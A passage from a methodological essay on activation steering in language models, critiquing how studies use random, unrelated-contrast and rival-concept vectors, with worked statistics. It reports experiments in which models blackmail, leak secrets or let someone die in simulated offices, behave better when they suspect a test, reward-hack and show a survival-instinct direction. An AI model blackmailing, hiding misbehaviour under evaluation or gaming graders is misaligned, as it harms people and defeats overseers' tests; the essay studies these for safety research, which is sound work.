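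Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not imply that the model feels anything, and that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage rather than a lasting mood. They do not treat emotions as a special kind of concept, and they expect that the same method could extract others, such as hunger or physical soreness. A soreness vector of the same length as the desperate vector would be an obvious control. If it raised the blackmail rate as much, desperation would no longer be a good explanation of the increase.

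### The same recipe on Gemma 4

*Gemotions* repeated the method on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It used the same 171 emotions and 100 topics, but a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, wrote the stories, which never named the emotion. It ran the blackmail scenario 100 times in each condition.

| Condition | Blackmail rate | Difference from no steering, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
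| Calm subtracted | 91% | +5 (−4 to 14) |
| Desperation added | 89% | +3 (−6 to 12) |
| No steering | 86% | – |
| Calm added | 82% | −4 (−14 to 6) |

*Gemotions* concludes that the 9-point spread demonstrates a causal influence, but the intervals calculated here from the published rates do not support that. Even the widest gap, between subtracting calm and adding it, has an interval from just below zero to 18 points. The four rates fall in the predicted order, but that would happen about one time in twelve if the vectors had no effect. Detecting a true rise from 86 to 89 per cent with 80 per cent power would take roughly 1,900 runs per condition.

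The high starting rate left little room for an increase, as *Gemotions* acknowledges, so the experiment does not contradict Anthropic's result either, but it agrees with it in direction only. None of the four conditions used a random vector, so even a reliable difference would not have shown that the emotions mattered.

### Matched random vectors

To make a matched random vector, a researcher draws a number from a normal distribution for every dimension of the residual stream, which gives a list g, and rescales it to the length of the steering vector v:

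r = g × (length of v / length of g)

The researcher then adds the control vector r at the same layer, token positions and strength as the concept vector v. If r changes the behaviour as much as v does, there is no reason to attribute the change to the concept that v is named after.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a fixed one is typically about 1/√n in size. GPT-2-XL has 1,600 dimensions, which gives a cosine of about 0.025, so a random vector moves the activations only about a fortieth as far along an honesty direction as an honesty vector of the same length. Random vectors are therefore good for detecting damage that any vector of that length would cause, but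 they are a weak test of whether the particular concept matters.

Turner and colleagues used a random vector as a control when they introduced the method. A random vector as long as their anger-minus-calm vector made no visible difference to what GPT-2-XL wrote, but one ten times as long did. At equal length, the anger vector changed the model's output tokens less than the random vector did. Pushes along directions that come from real text may disrupt language models less than pushes in arbitrary directions, which matters for the blackmail results.

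Some steering vectors clearly outperform random ones. In one setting reported by *Genesis Steering*, vectors built from random subsets of the training examples produced the target behaviour in about 70 per cent of cases, while a random direction never produced it. But *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) found vectors that did not. It steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays and compared each chosen vector with 20 random ones on F1, a score that combines how many cases a model finds with how many of its positive answers are correct. Random vectors could shift F1 by large amounts. For one model, CheXOne, the vectors built from pneumonia text, from answer bias and from images all had effects within or near the random range. Without that comparison, a researcher could have concluded that activating the concept of pneumonia improves diagnosis.

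The control has to match both the method and the size of the steering. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, so it tested planes that included random directions. When the plane combined one random direction with one meaningful one, refusal became noticeably harder to control in most models, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct remained easy to steer. Such a plane still contains the direction under test, so successful steering with it is not evidence that the concept is irrelevant.

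The number of random vectors limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the steering vector is no different in kind from the k random vectors tested, it will still have the largest effect of all k + 1 with probability 1/(k + 1). With four random vectors, that probability is one in five, and it takes 19 to reach the conventional threshold of one in twenty.

### Calm and desperation in Gemma 3

One researcher ran the blackmail scenario with random vectors and a separate coherence score, using Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. The steering vector came from 20 pairs of sentences, with each pair describing one situation in a desperate tone and a calm one. The researcher added it at layer 16 and compared it with four random vectors of the same length. Each condition had 15 to 20 runs, and the intervals in the table assume 15.

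| Steering | Blackmail | 95% interval | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 0–20% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 4–38% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 42–85% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 55–93% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 0–20% | 7% |
| Four random vectors, strength 2 | 0% | 0–20% for each | 0% |

At strength 1, calm steering lowered the blackmail rate, but there is no good evidence that desperate steering raised it. The model resorted to blackmail in 2 of 15 runs under calm steering, 10 of 15 without steering and 12 of 15 under desperate steering. The fall of 53 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval from 18 to 74, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. The rise of 13 points has an interval from −18 to 41, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about two times in three. A study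 designed to detect a rise from 67 to 80 per cent would need about 170 runs per condition.

The result for the desperate runs also depends heavily on the denominator. The blackmail rate and the coherence rate were both 80 per cent, so if none of the incoherent runs counted as blackmail, every coherent run did. Among coherent runs alone, the rise would then be from 67 to 100 per cent. This larger rise is less trustworthy because steering determined which runs stayed coherent, and the model might have held back from blackmail in the runs that broke down if they had stayed coherent.

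The researcher's main argument for a specific effect relies on the results at strength 2. Calm steering at that strength eliminated blackmail and left 73 per cent of the outputs coherent, while every random vector left none coherent. As the researcher points out, the random vectors' blackmail rate of zero is uninformative because a model that writes nonsense cannot carry out blackmail. Their coherence scores do show that the calm direction is not interchangeable with a random one, but they are much weaker evidence that the concept of calm is responsible for the drop in blackmail. Turner and colleagues' anger vector was also less disruptive than a random vector, so a vector for some unrelated contrast might leave Gemma 3 just as coherent and change the blackmail rate too.

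The experiments include no random vector at strength 1, where the result is cleanest. This gap matters because, earlier in the same project, a random vector of the same size suppressed blackmail just as much as the direction the researcher first tried. That direction separated runs ending in blackmail from runs in which the model held back.

The difference between calm and desperate steering does not replace a random-vector control either, because a random vector can also push behaviour one way when added and the other way when subtracted. A reader's comment on *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a post about a vector representing who grades the model's answers, reports a test of one random vector on Qwen3.6-27B. At strength 0.3, the model leaked confidential information in 94 per cent of runs with the vector subtracted and 48 per cent with it added. In a scenario where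 the model could bring about someone's death, the corresponding rates were 54 and 36 per cent. Both scenarios are from the same family as the blackmail test. The gaps were much smaller at strength 0.1, and the vector made little difference to truthfulness, cheating on graded tasks or personality at either strength. The test covered only one random vector, but if that vector had been named after a plausible concept, the results would have looked like evidence that the concept controlled the behaviour.

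A probe using the direction that had failed to steer the model could still distinguish runs heading for blackmail from the others. By the end of the model's reasoning it scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet steering with that direction at three different layers only moved the blackmail rate from 67 per cent to between 53 and 60, which is within the noise. Walsh and Barkett found the same gap between reading and steering with gambling. The failed direction and the desperate one have a cosine of about 0.75, which makes the gap more surprising here, but each still has a component perpendicular to the other about two thirds as long as the whole vector, so they can easily have different effects. The researcher also used them at different layers and on different scales. The researcher estimates about an 80 per cent chance that the calm and desperate effect is real, but only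 about a 50 per cent chance that emotion explains it.

### A blackmail rate of zero

The researcher also tried to remove the failed direction altogether. This method, called ablation, deletes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction d of length 1:

h ← h − (h · d)d

After ablation at all 48 layers, the blackmail rate dropped from 67 per cent to 0, but the coherence rate was also 0. The researcher read the outputs and found that all 15 runs repeated the same few junk tokens, including "poetrylovers" and "columnspan", for about 8,000 characters until the model hit its length limit.

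Ablating random directions did similar damage in three of five attempts. This is surprising because a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions usually accounts for a tiny part of any activation, so deleting it should change almost nothing. Gemma 3 may be unusually fragile under this operation, or the code may have a flaw. Either way, the collapse is not evidence about what the ablated direction represents.

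Any measure that counts bad behaviour will improve when steering breaks the model, because a broken model doesn't lie, leak secrets or comply with harmful requests. A researcher who scores only the behaviour will therefore tend to choose the steering strengths that do the most damage, and an automatic search for the best strength will do so faster.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* presents the trade-off better, by plotting the effect and the damage as separate curves against steering strength. The experiment steered Gemma 3 models of several sizes towards saying that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl, using a vector made from the words "owl" and "hawk". The smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left them able to solve simple programming problems, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. On two more questions, tried on the three smaller models,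 the range of strengths between effect and damage again narrowed as model size increased.

The evidence for that trend is weak because the damage curve comes from five programming problems and each vector comes from a single pair of words. The author also suspects that steering a model towards a plain falsehood is unusually hard. But if the usable range does shrink in larger models, a strength that is safe in one model may make another incoherent, and researchers will have to measure coherence separately in each model.

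### A vector about bookshelves

A vector built from an unrelated contrast can test whether any contrast between real sentences could have had the same effect, which a random vector cannot do. A striking example comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model refrains from blackmail because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do in real use.

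Anthropic has therefore steered models to suppress their awareness of being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how its researchers did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using sparse autoencoder features and contrastive pairs stating that a scenario was fictional or real. The model then said less often that it was being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. In that card's tests, one vector raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, while random controls had "substantially smaller effects".

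The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated this kind of experiment on GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The team followed the method in Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6, added its vectors at all layers at once and used the blackmail scenario. It also tested mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not crippled the model. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post.

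Some of the vectors came from pairs of sentences contrasting a test with real deployment, and others from pairs unrelated to testing or safety. One unrelated pair contrasted "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" with a sentence that put the book on the top shelf. The shelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. When the team steered GLM-5 towards the bottom shelf, it typically resorted to blackmail. When they steered it towards the top shelf, it often said that it was in an evaluation, and it did not blackmail anyone.

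Smith gives no rates or numbers of runs, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for "about as much". Still, the pattern is hard to explain as general damage to the model, because the two directions had opposite effects on an outcome that requires a plan and a coherent email.

Nobody has shown why the shelf vector had this effect, but some contributing causes are likely. The vector was built from only one pair of sentences, so it also carries whatever else the model associates with "top" and "bottom". Adding it at every layer lets small effects accumulate. The scenario may also be very sensitive. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of some behaviour. If the model is evenly balanced, the rate rises from 50 to 73 per cent, but if the starting rate is 2 per cent, it rises only to 5. The same arbitrary vector can therefore change the rate much more in one blackmail test than in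 another.

Unrelated vectors are still a useful baseline, although Smith rejects them because they are not neutral. If a placebo helps patients as much as a drug does, we doubt the claim made for the drug and keep using placebos. It would be a mistake, though, to test only one unrelated vector and define its effect as zero. Testing a dozen would show how much contrasts with arbitrary content usually move the blackmail rate, and an evaluation vector would need to move it further.

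According to Smith, the team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real tendency to behave better when tested. The shelf result is compatible with that view, since remarks about being tested became common and blackmail disappeared under top-shelf steering, as one would expect if the model holds back when it suspects a test. But the effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength. One vector reduced both the remarks and the rate of blackmail in runs without such remarks, which a simple account of evaluation awareness does not predict. The experiment does not settle whether models game tests, but it undermines inferring what a vector does inside the model from the sentences used to make it.

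The small effects Anthropic found with random controls are not conclusive either. Other models may respond differently, and a random direction is probably a weaker control than a vector built from real sentences.

### Rules for controls

A study that claims a specific effect should test at least 19 random vectors at every strength for which it makes the claim, with enough runs for each vector. If the true rate is 50 per cent and each vector gets 15 runs, twenty vectors with no effect would still give rates from about 26 to 74 per cent, and almost no steering vector could stand out against that range. With 200 runs each, the range shrinks to roughly 43 to 57 per cent. That requires 4,000 runs per strength, which takes little compute for short questions but a lot when each run is a long office simulation.

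Researchers should next test several unrelated-contrast vectors, preferably a dozen or more. They should build these the same way as the vector under test, with as many pairs and the same kind of text. They should rescale them all to the same length, and both add and subtract each one, because no one can predict which way a vector for an unrelated concept, such as a bookshelf, will shift the behaviour. If they chose the layer and strength that gave the vector under test its largest effect, they should run the same search for each control.

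Coherence needs its own score, from a judge who is not also scoring the behaviour. The clearest way to report the results is to sort all the runs into coherent blackmail, coherent restraint and incoherent text, so that readers can work out any rate they want and see how many runs became incoherent at each steering strength. *Genesis Steering* similarly lists degenerate and off-task answers separately. In one of its settings, a random direction made 8 per cent of the answers degenerate, which a single success rate would not have shown.

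Finally, someone has to read the outputs. For most conditions, it is enough to read a random sample of both control and steered outputs without knowing which is which. A rate of exactly 0 or 100 per cent is a reason to read every output from that condition.

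## Testing whether the named concept does the work

A steering vector can outperform every random vector and still change behaviour through a concept other than the one it is named after. Suppose an "honesty" vector actually makes a model more cautious. The model will admit more mistakes, and because no random vector has that effect, the honesty vector will pass the control. Comparing it with a vector for an unrelated contrast, like the one about bookshelves, will not reveal the problem either, because that vector has nothing to do with caution. To test whether honesty is responsible, a researcher has to compare the vector with one for a closely related concept, such as caution.

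The choice of comparison vectors can change the verdict for one model and not for another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an experiment on simple word tasks with comparison vectors of equal length. In Llama, the vector for the right task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three non-random comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. With only the random vector for comparison, the effect in Qwen would have looked specific to the task.

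### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, turned this comparison into a formal four-step test. They used two competing ethical theories. For a Kantian deontologist, an act is right if the principle behind it is one that everyone could follow. For an act utilitarian, what counts is how much better or worse off the act leaves people. Followers of either might refuse to deceive a friend, but for different reasons, and they would disagree about a lie that saves a life.

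1. Build a vector for each theory by the same recipe. Xu and Sun gave a model moral dilemmas with a neutral instruction to decide and explain, then the same dilemmas with an instruction to apply one of the theories. The vector is the average difference in activations at the last token of the prompt.
2. Steer with each vector on new dilemmas, and score every answer for both theories. A judge model awarded up to two points each for the standard the answer used, for applying it to the case, and for supporting the conclusion with it. Dividing by six gives a score from 0 to 1.
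3. Compare the two vectors on the same score. The Kantian vector's specificity is the Kantian score it produces minus the Kantian score that the utilitarian vector produces. Do the same for the utilitarian score and average the two results.
4. Check whether the average is smaller than a useful margin. Xu and Sun chose 1/12, which is half of one judging point. The vectors fail the test if the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent interval falls below 1/12 and an exact significance test agrees.

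In symbols, with Y for a score and v for a vector,

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Suppose unsteered answers score 0.50 for both theories. The Kantian vector raises both scores to 0.62, and the utilitarian vector raises both to 0.60. The specificity is then 0.02 on the Kantian score (0.62 − 0.60) and −0.02 on the utilitarian score (0.60 − 0.62), which averages to zero. The Kantian vector's effect on the Kantian score alone, a gain of 0.12, would have looked like a success. Averaging matters because one vector may be stronger than the other, which raises one specificity and lowers the other. These effects cancel completely only if both scores are equally sensitive to whatever the two vectors have in common.

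Prompting is the positive control. If explicitly asking the model for Kantian reasoning did not separate the scores, the problem might be the judge rather than the vectors.

### Two theories and two tones

Xu and Sun ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives their main comparison, pooled over 32 dilemmas. The prompting and vector columns use the same measure, so they are directly comparable. The margin is 0.083.

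| Model | Prompting | Vectors | 95% interval for vectors | Pairs of identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.037 | 5% |
| OLMo | 0.90 | 0.012 | −0.005 to 0.030 | 8% |
| Qwen | 0.97 | 0.001 | −0.012 to 0.014 | 33% |

The last column doesn't depend on a judge. In a third of cases, Qwen wrote the same answer word for word whichever vector Xu and Sun added, though many of those answers were also identical to the one it wrote without steering.

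This experiment used weak steering, so its result is less convincing than it looks. The strongest dose was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' natural length, which is the size of the shift that the instruction produces. In 14 of the 15 cases that Xu and Sun examined for another purpose, the two scores changed by less than 1/12 in total. Two vectors that barely change either score can hardly differ by 1/12 in their effects, so the experiment was almost certain to find them equivalent.

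A second experiment at higher doses is more informative, although it covers only eight dilemmas. Xu and Sun also ran a comparison that the method ought to pass, building vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones in the same way and scoring the answers for both.

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories, natural length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Theories, twice natural length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
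| Tones, natural length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tones, twice natural length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At twice the natural length, the tone vectors passed in all three models, and each moved answers towards its own tone. The theory vectors passed only in OLMo, where both lowered the utilitarian score but the Kantian vector lowered it more, and the quality of the text fell somewhat. In Llama and Qwen, the intervals at that dose reach 0.14 and 0.11, so a useful difference remains possible. The claim that the two theories' vectors are interchangeable is therefore well supported only at weak doses. At stronger doses, the vectors are still far less specific than prompting, which separated the scores by 0.8 or more.

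### Shared and specific components

Any two vectors split exactly into a part they share and a part that distinguishes them:

s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

The Kantian vector is then s + d and the utilitarian vector is s − d. Suppose an imaginary model has two activations, with v_K = (4, 1) and v_U = (4, −1). The shared part, s, is (4, 0) and the specific part, d, is (0, 1), so d makes up 1/17, or about 6 per cent, of each vector's squared length. The cosine between the two vectors is 15/17, or about 0.88.

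Suppose each unit of the first activation raises both scores by 0.03, and each unit of the second raises the Kantian score by 0.03 and lowers the utilitarian one by 0.03. The Kantian vector then raises the Kantian score by 0.15, and the utilitarian vector raises the same score by 0.09. The specificity is the difference, 0.06, which is below the margin even though the Kantian vector's gain looks reasonable on its own. Two vectors of the same length pointing along d and −d would have a specificity of 0.25, about four times as much.

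These proportions are close to what Xu and Sun found. The two theories' vectors had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, and the specific part made up 5 to 8 per cent of their squared length. The tone vectors had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with their better results.

The shared part seems to represent a request to apply a theory, regardless of which one. It aligned more closely with an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework than with a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the theories' definitions. Xu and Sun extracted vectors for three more theories, including Aristotelian virtue ethics, and every pair among the five had a cosine of at least 0.6 in every model. The request isn't confined to ethics, because the part shared by an economic and a legal perspective had a cosine of about 0.7 with the ethical one. For virtue ethics, they measured only these cosines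 and did no steering, so we don't know how a virtue-ethics vector would affect a model's behaviour.

The obvious remedy is to steer along d alone. At its natural length, d produced about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than a random vector as long as the theory vectors. The random vector lowered the utilitarian score but didn't change the Kantian score, which made the answers look slightly more Kantian. When lengthened, d produced between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's effect before the text deteriorated, while a random vector of similar length produced at most an eighth. So d does influence which theory the answers follow, but much less than an instruction does.

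The part of a vector that is specific to one concept can be small but reliable. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) examines subliminal learning, in which one model passes on a trait, such as love of a particular animal, through text that never mentions it. Between 77 and 95 per cent of the reproducible shift was common to all traits, but the trait-specific pattern from one half of the data still identified the right animal in the other half for at least 93 per cent of 28 animals. A high cosine between two vectors is therefore a reason to run the competing-target test on behaviour, but it doesn't replace that test.

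Researchers can also remove a shared part by subtracting the average of many related vectors, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with 171 emotions. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) did the same with 201 mathematical concepts, but the vectors still steered poorly. Gangloff checked the steered text with a readout, the projection of the text's activations onto the concept vector. Inserting one sentence about a concept into a text raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and a judge model detected the difference. Steering raised the readout more, by 0.21, but the judge detected no difference. So if a researcher uses the honesty vector's own readout to check that honesty steering took effect, the check can succeed without any visible change in the model's writing.

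### Choosing a rival for a virtue

Sun and Zhang's altruism vector led the model to give away slightly more than half of its $100. An even split is also fair, so fairness could also explain the result. A fairness vector built from the same dilemmas might have raised the gift just as much. A game where the other player already has $100 would help distinguish the two explanations, because giving nothing would then be fair but might not be altruistic.

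Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector may work largely by weakening the effect of an order to lie, so the most pressing rival explanation is disobedience. A disobedience vector could be built from pairs in which the model follows or ignores a harmless instruction, such as a request to answer in French. If that vector raised honesty on MASK as much as theirs did, the honesty label would be wrong, although their vector would still be useful.

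The measure must also distinguish between the rival explanations. *Where Paths Split* (2026) describes a method for moving a model between the same two ethical theories. It measures success by the probability that the model names one theory or the other in a fixed opening phrase, partly because it is hard to judge how utilitarian a free answer is. This measures only the model's wording. It also forces a choice between the two names, so it cannot detect an answer that draws more heavily on both theories.

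Xu and Sun's measure has weaknesses. When a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, re-scored part of the data, its utilitarian scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.43 to 0.68, but its Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34 and were 0.26 to 0.39 lower. The two judges still placed every main-experiment result they both scored on the same side of the margin. The first judge may also be too generous. In a dilemma about a student suspected of cheating, OLMo's unsteered answer recommended following school policy because that is fair, and the judge gave it 0.83 for both theories, which left a vector little room to raise either score. The Kantian prompt separated the two scores mainly by lowering the utilitarian one to zero.

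The models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the theories may be further apart in larger ones. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from probes trained in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Probes for deontology worked partly on scenarios about virtue, whereas probes for commonsense morality failed badly on scenarios about justice. But the probes also relied on surface features of the test templates, so some of the overlap may come from the templates.

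Xu and Sun also added their vectors only from the last token of the prompt onwards. They replaced that token's activations at every layer with the ones a Kantian or utilitarian instruction would have produced, and this had almost none of the effect of giving the instruction. They conclude that an instruction works through its own tokens. Herbster and colleagues steered the prompt's tokens and found much larger effects, so Xu and Sun's negative result may not extend to steering those tokens.

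### Pairs that vary two things

Contrasting two rival concepts removes what they share but leaves every difference between them. The vector in *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* has this problem. The researchers built it for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt of each pair that a script would verify the answer and in the other that a human would evaluate it.

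Steering towards the script made the model more willing to let someone die and to leak secrets in simulated offices. It also made the model less agreeable and more likely to repeat common misconceptions. Other results conflicted with these. In a text adventure the model killed more but deceived less, and steering towards the human grader increased sycophancy. The researchers suggested that the vector shifts the model's whole persona, but said they were unsure how to interpret it.

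A commenter noticed that a script checks whether an answer is correct, whereas a person rates how good it is. The pairs therefore varied both who grades and what earns a high grade. To separate the two, the commenter wrote prompts for all four combinations of machine or human (M or H) with correctness or quality (C or Q), and computed two directions from the activations:

grader = ½[(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]

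criterion = ½[(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

The criterion and grader directions add up to MC − HQ, the contrast in the original pairs. The original vector had a cosine of 0.76 with the criterion direction and 0.66 with the grader direction, so its name described the smaller component. It also had a cosine of 0.54 with a contrast between machines and people that involved no grading. Its cosines with "ruthless versus ethical" and "exploit versus cooperate" were close to zero, so the geometry would not have predicted the violence.

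The commenter then removed the part of each direction that it shared with the other, and steered with what was left. The table gives results at a strength of 0.1, first for steering towards the human end and then for steering towards the script end. The reward-hacking gap is the difference between an answer's score under a stated marking rule and its general quality.

| Vector | Lets someone die | Leaks secrets | Reward-hacking gap | Truthful answers |
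|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 13 → 23 | 87.0% → 82.3% |
| Grader only | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 | 87.0% → 83.8% |
| Criterion only | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% | 18 → 15 | 84.8% → 84.2% |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% | 18 → 17 | 84.1% → 85.1% |

The harmful actions depend on the criterion, while reward hacking and truthfulness depend on the grader. Neither component alone reproduces the whole pattern, which is evidence against the idea that automated grading activates a single persona.

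The split is less certain for the harmful actions than for the rest. The commenter does not give the number of runs, but every rate is a multiple of 2 per cent, which suggests 50 runs. If so, the interval for the criterion vector's 22-point rise in deaths is about 4 to 40 points. The grader vector also raised deaths at a strength of 0.3, from 32 to 74 per cent, but the commenter discounts the results for harmful actions at that strength because the random vector changed them too.

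A confounded vector can also hide an effect. At a strength of 0.3, the original vector left the model's rating for Machiavellianism at 34, the same as without steering. The grader vector raised it to 44, and the criterion vector lowered it to 27. Anyone who tested only the original vector at that strength would have concluded that the grader makes no difference to that trait.

In reply, the researchers described two further vectors, one contrasting a human grader with no mention of grading and the other doing the same for an automated grader. The vectors had a cosine of about 0.8, and the researchers suggested that both contain a direction for the presence of a grader, much like the shared request in Xu and Sun's experiments. Steering towards the human grader reduced harmful actions, but steering away from it did not increase them, so they inferred that the harm comes from the automated side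 of the contrast. They agreed that the study needed baselines such as a shelf vector and a generic contrast between robots and people. They also mentioned preliminary results in which a contrast between two automated graders, a reward model and a script, changed some of the same behaviours. If those results are confirmed, the difference between people and machines cannot be the whole explanation.

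Pairs for a virtue can easily have the same flaw. If the honest answer in every pair is also the unwelcome one, the vector will combine honesty with bluntness. The commenter's design solves this with little extra work. A researcher would write honest and dishonest answers in both welcome and unwelcome versions, compute one direction for honesty and another for unwelcomeness, and test which one changes the model's behaviour.

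### Side effects on 67 behaviours

Testing one rival at a time doesn't show how many rivals there are. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours at once, from concision to empathy, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. They applied each vector at five strengths to up to 96 prompts, and a judge model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. For each pair of vector and behaviour, they fitted a line to the ratings against steering strength.

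Between 33 and 50 per cent of the combinations showed a reliable side effect, an average of 22 to 33 per vector. A typical side effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control experiment, random vectors at 7.5 times the usual strength changed ratings by about 0.007 points. Nearly all of these side effects would therefore have been larger than a random vector's effect, and a researcher who had measured only one of them could have named the vector after it.

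One pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in these effects. It ranges from brief answers to ones in which the model takes initiative, explains at length and gives examples. Length itself explained at most 19 per cent of the variation. Many virtues probably overlap partly with this pattern, since an honest answer often includes a caveat and a kind one often includes an offer of help. A researcher who reports that a vector increases kindness should check whether a vector for thoroughness also increases it.

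In Ong and colleagues' experiments, the size of the effects also depended more on which behaviour they measured than on which they steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5 to 15 per cent. Some ratings move under almost any vector, and if an "altruism" rating were one of them, many different vectors would look altruistic.

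Comparing the directions of two vectors is a poor substitute for measuring their effects. Cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in those effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, whereas side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues did better by learning from unsteered text how activations change between layers. They got the sign right for 68 to 78 per cent of the largest effects they predicted, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. A researcher could use such forecasts to choose which rival concepts to test.

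A judge model produced the ratings, and only one person, an author of the paper, checked them. That author rated examples of 15 behaviours, and the judge met the agreed standard on only four, though empathy was one of them.

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* examines empathy, a trait close to a virtue. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for asking exploratory questions raised that component of empathy by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered emotional acknowledgement by 0.23. The drop was smaller in the Qwen and Mistral models. The vectors for the two components are nearly perpendicular in all three models, so the angle between them did not indicate that steering one would lower the other. The paper suggests that the questions replace the sympathetic sentences. Whether a vector makes a model more empathetic therefore depends on which component the researcher measures.

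### Answers that were already likely

Many steering vectors may strengthen whatever answer the model already favours, rather than act on a concept. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer's basin as the set of all continuations that lead to it, and the basin's mass as their total probability. It proposes that directions named after correctness or safety mostly track this mass. If so, steering along such a direction should give the largest relative boost to the answer that was most probable before steering.

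One study steered Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety, using a single fixed vector built from the average difference between correct and incorrect answers. Steering gave a larger boost to whichever answer was already more likely, even when that answer was incorrect.

Their probing results support the same conclusion. They trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one to which the model gave a higher likelihood. In Qwen2.5-7B, these probes still chose the correct answer to 78 per cent of new science questions, compared with 79 per cent for the best probes trained on all kinds of pairs. Capable models tend to give correct answers a high likelihood, so a probe for likelihood can be mistaken for a probe for truth.

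The same mechanism could produce a false claim about honesty. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of answering truthfully on 80 of 100 prompts and a 30 per cent chance on the other 20, for an average of 62 per cent. A vector that only strengthens whichever answer is already more likely might move the 70s to 78 and the 30s to 22. The average would rise to about 67 per cent and the model would look more honest, although it would lie more often on the 20 prompts where it already lied more often than not.

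A researcher can check whether a vector merely strengthens the answer the model already favours by sorting the test prompts by which answer it favours without steering. A vector that acts on honesty should make the truthful answer more likely even on prompts where the unsteered model favours the lie. Several published results seem to meet that standard. Herbster and colleagues' model mostly deflected without steering and was mostly honest with it. Panickssery and colleagues' survival-instinct vector raised the average probability of an answer from well under half to well over half. Strengthening the answer the model already favoured would not easily explain either result, though neither team reported the effect separately for prompts where the unsteered model favoured the other answer.

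The evidence for the hypothesis is also narrow. Yu, Li and colleagues tested steering on one small model, comparing two fixed answers at a time, and they acknowledge that probabilities are much harder to estimate for free text. Their result is most worrying for virtue claims that rest on multiple-choice questions, where the model often favours the virtuous option before steering.

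## Measuring how large and how even the effect is

A vector can strengthen a behaviour on average while weakening it on many individual prompts. Tan and colleagues were the first to measure how often this happens. They built a vector from part of each of 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about an assistant's personality and attitudes, and tested it on held-out questions from the same set. In several sets, the vector weakened the intended behaviour on almost half of the test questions.

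### Steerability and reversed inputs

Tan and colleagues score each question by the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour, meaning the model's raw score for that answer minus its raw score for the other one. They measure this number, m, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's steerability:

s = Σ (αᵢ − ᾱ)(mᵢ − m̄) / Σ (αᵢ − ᾱ)²

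Here ᾱ and m̄ are the averages over the strengths tested. A slope of 1 means that each extra unit of strength adds 1 to the log-odds. If the slope is negative, the vector does the opposite of what its name suggests, and the input counts as reversed.

Suppose a researcher tests an honesty vector on five questions at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The entries are invented log-odds of the honest answer. For these strengths, the slope is the value at 1 minus the value at −1, divided by two.

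| Question | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Slope |
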